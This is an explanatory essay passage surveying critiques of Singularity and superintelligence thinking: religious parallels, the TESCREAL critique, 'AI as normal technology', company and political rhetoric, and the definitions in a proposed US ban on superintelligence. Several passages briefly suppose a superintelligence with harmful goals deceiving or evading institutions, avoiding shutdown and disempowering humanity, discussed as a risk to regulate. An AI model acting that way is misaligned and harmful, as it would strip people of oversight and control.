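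In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the ideas of Moravec and Kurzweil in detail with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In that writing, believers feel out of place in a corrupt world and expect a perfect new one, where they will live in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil, who see the biological body as a limitation, expect intelligent machines to create a paradise, and promise people new life as computer minds.

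Faruque calls Kurzweil's view "techno-millenarianism", meaning a technological version of the belief that one event will remake the world. Kurzweil's own writing supports the comparison. He expects people to be able to have spiritual experiences at will, and machines to pray and meditate. He predicts that in the final stage of evolution, intelligence will spread through the universe and turn matter into computers. The universe will then become aware of itself, which he interprets as the emergence of God.

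A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. The prediction that an asteroid will destroy civilization is just as apocalyptic, but astronomers can test it by calculating the asteroid's orbit. The comparison with religion fits Kurzweil's hopes much better than the idea of an intelligence explosion, since neither Good's argument nor Yudkowsky's warning includes a promise of heaven or salvation.

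Someone who hopes that machines will make them immortal has a motive to expect the machines in time, which is a reason to check their forecasts for wishful thinking. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the Singularity. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found no clear sign that forecasters in general chose dates within their own lifetimes. But over a third of the predictions were for 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made, which suggests that many were little better than guesses.

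The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, treated the resemblance as a practical problem. Faruque lists four habits of thought that Hughes warned about: expecting a perfect future, becoming convinced of doom, assuming that nothing one does matters, and believing that one's own group alone can bring about the great event. Yudkowsky showed at least two of these habits when he wrote in 1998 that the Singularity happens to every species and that no deliberate choice could keep humanity from it. Someone could avoid all four habits and still expect superintelligence by 2045.

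Faruque also has a philosophical objection that does not depend on the comparison with religion. Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern of information, but Islamic philosophers hold that consciousness is a direct presence to oneself, which exists before any thought or mental image. If they are right, no algorithm could produce a self, and copying the information in a brain would not copy the person, so Kurzweil could not live on in a machine as he hopes. A functionalist would ask why brains can have this presence and computers cannot, and answering that would require an argument about consciousness in general. The objection is not about what machines can do, so a machine without a self could still be dangerous.

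### The TESCREAL critique

*The TESCREAL bundle*, a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former transhumanist, makes a political criticism. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is Max More's early form of transhumanism, and cosmism here is a modern movement whose followers hope to spread intelligence through space. The rationalists are mainly the community around Yudkowsky. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

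Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and ideas, and that together they explain why companies treat AGI as an obvious goal. They trace the ideas to the eugenics movement of the early 20th century, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres think the old prejudices survive in the ranking of people by intelligence. They also think pursuing AGI concentrates power and harms marginalized people now, while talk of safety and benefits to humanity helps companies avoid responsibility.

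Transhumanists reply that they want individuals to choose their own enhancements, whereas eugenicists used state power to sterilize people against their will. This difference is important, but free choices could still put pressure on people who do not want enhancements or cannot afford them. Torres was already using the term in 2023, when Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh also objected that it lumps together people with very different politics.

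The second reply is a good one. The bundle includes people who want to build superintelligence quickly and people, such as Yudkowsky, who want to stop anyone from building it, so membership is a poor guide to what someone thinks companies should do. The history may explain why certain people became interested in AGI, but it can't show whether AGI is possible or dangerous.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test a system for a specific purpose, such as recognizing tumors, because they know what it should do and under what conditions. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test an AGI for safety, because nobody can list everything it should do. They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead. Developers do test general models on thousands of tasks, but a model that does brilliantly on one task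 may fail at an easier one. People know much more about how doctors' abilities go together, so a hospital can let doctors practice without testing them on every possible patient. Although Gebru and Torres think fears of superintelligence distract from present harms, they agree with Yudkowsky that narrow systems are safer.

### Institutions and the pace of change

Other critics accept that AI will be transformative but doubt that superintelligence could remake society by itself. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously without becoming anything like a new species. They think utopian and dystopian writers both wrongly imagine AI as a separate, highly independent being.

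*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles between what AI can do and what it changes. People who take only AI's power seriously are "technological determinists", who expect superintelligence to sweep the obstacles aside. Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. People who take only the obstacles seriously want to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously.

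Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist might predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A defender of existing institutions might reply that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but they think the defender should also ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators would need to change.

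Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, a leading AI company, partly agree. In a passage Conitzer quotes, they write that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". They expect such bottlenecks to set the pace of change for most people even if AI research becomes extremely fast.

This argument is strong against a sudden paradise but weaker against a sudden disaster, because an attack on a power grid, unlike a new medicine, does not need approval from regulators. A superintelligence with harmful goals would have no reason to wait for institutions it could deceive or avoid. Kapoor and colleagues answer that making models safe is only one of many defenses, and that the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Measures such as securing computer networks would help against human criminals as well as AI. Whether they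 would be enough against a superintelligence depends on which of Conitzer's levels it reached.

### How companies and politicians use the words

Sam Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* begins "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He described AI's help with AI research as an early form of self-improvement. His forecasts included AI that could discover new ideas in 2026 and robots that could do useful physical work in 2027. Altman kept Vinge's comparison with a black hole but described a future that people could largely foresee and get used to.

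Elon Musk wrote "We have entered the Singularity" in January 2026, in reply to a software founder who had posted about how much programming he had done over the holidays. Faster programming fits the idea of accelerating change, but it does not show that a superhuman intelligence exists or that AI can improve itself without people.

"Superintelligence" and "self-improvement" have also become advertising terms. Conitzer quotes the website of a startup named Recursive, which says it is developing "safe, self-improving superintelligence". He points out that nobody yet has a clear framework for predicting what such a system would do, so the word "safe" is hard to justify. When Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, he warned that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

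In a speech to the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump used "super intelligence" as another name for AI in general. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents because "artificial" made it sound fake. Under that usage, the term also covers narrow AI, such as spam filters.

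The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, though it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. One of those employees, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong".

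A legal ban needs a definition, and the sponsors have given more than one. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, include machines that only match people. The definition that Common Dreams quotes requires a machine to exceed them:

| Definition | Ability compared with people | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI (Kurzweil's sense) | Matches or exceeds | The whole range of human intelligence |
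| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Greatly exceeds | Virtually all domains of interest |
| One-page summary of the bill | Matches or exceeds | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| Definition quoted by Common Dreams | Exceeds | Most domains |

The summary's definition is closer to AGI than to Bostrom's superintelligence, and it also covers any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach this level. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced his plan on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as AGI. If it did qualify, it might have been illegal under the summary's definition on the day it went on sale. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) similarly argues that AI already in use has traits the bill would ban.

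Both definitions also include any AI able to disempower humanity, even if it is worse than people at many other things. This part is closer to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear, but it is harder to test because regulators could not wait for an AI to try. They would have to judge from its performance on related tasks, such as hacking, persuasion and avoiding shutdown, and decide what level of ability in each was too dangerous.

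Casar has stressed that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement. A court would again need to know what counts, since AI already writes much of the code used to develop new models, while people choose the goals and supply the computers. Conitzer's working group soon realized that it had to define the term more clearly. He asks, for example, whether a process would count if people still had to approve each step.

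Vinge thought a ban would fail even if every government was terrified of superintelligence, because better AI offered such great advantages that a country giving it up would only ensure that someone else developed it first. Participants at the event Conitzer attended disagreed about whether this was a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did.

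Which of them is right depends on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose a country values winning the race at 10, a catastrophe at −100, and a world where nobody builds superintelligence at 0. If its rival holds back, going ahead makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 9%, where 0.91 × 10 roughly equals 0.09 × 100. Above that, each country would rather wait if it can be sure the other is waiting too, so they would need a way to check on each other more than a way to resist the temptation to race.

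A bill from Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. They compare its penalties of up to 20 years in prison with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is. An agreement on superintelligence would need a test that gives inspectors from rival countries the same result for the same machine.
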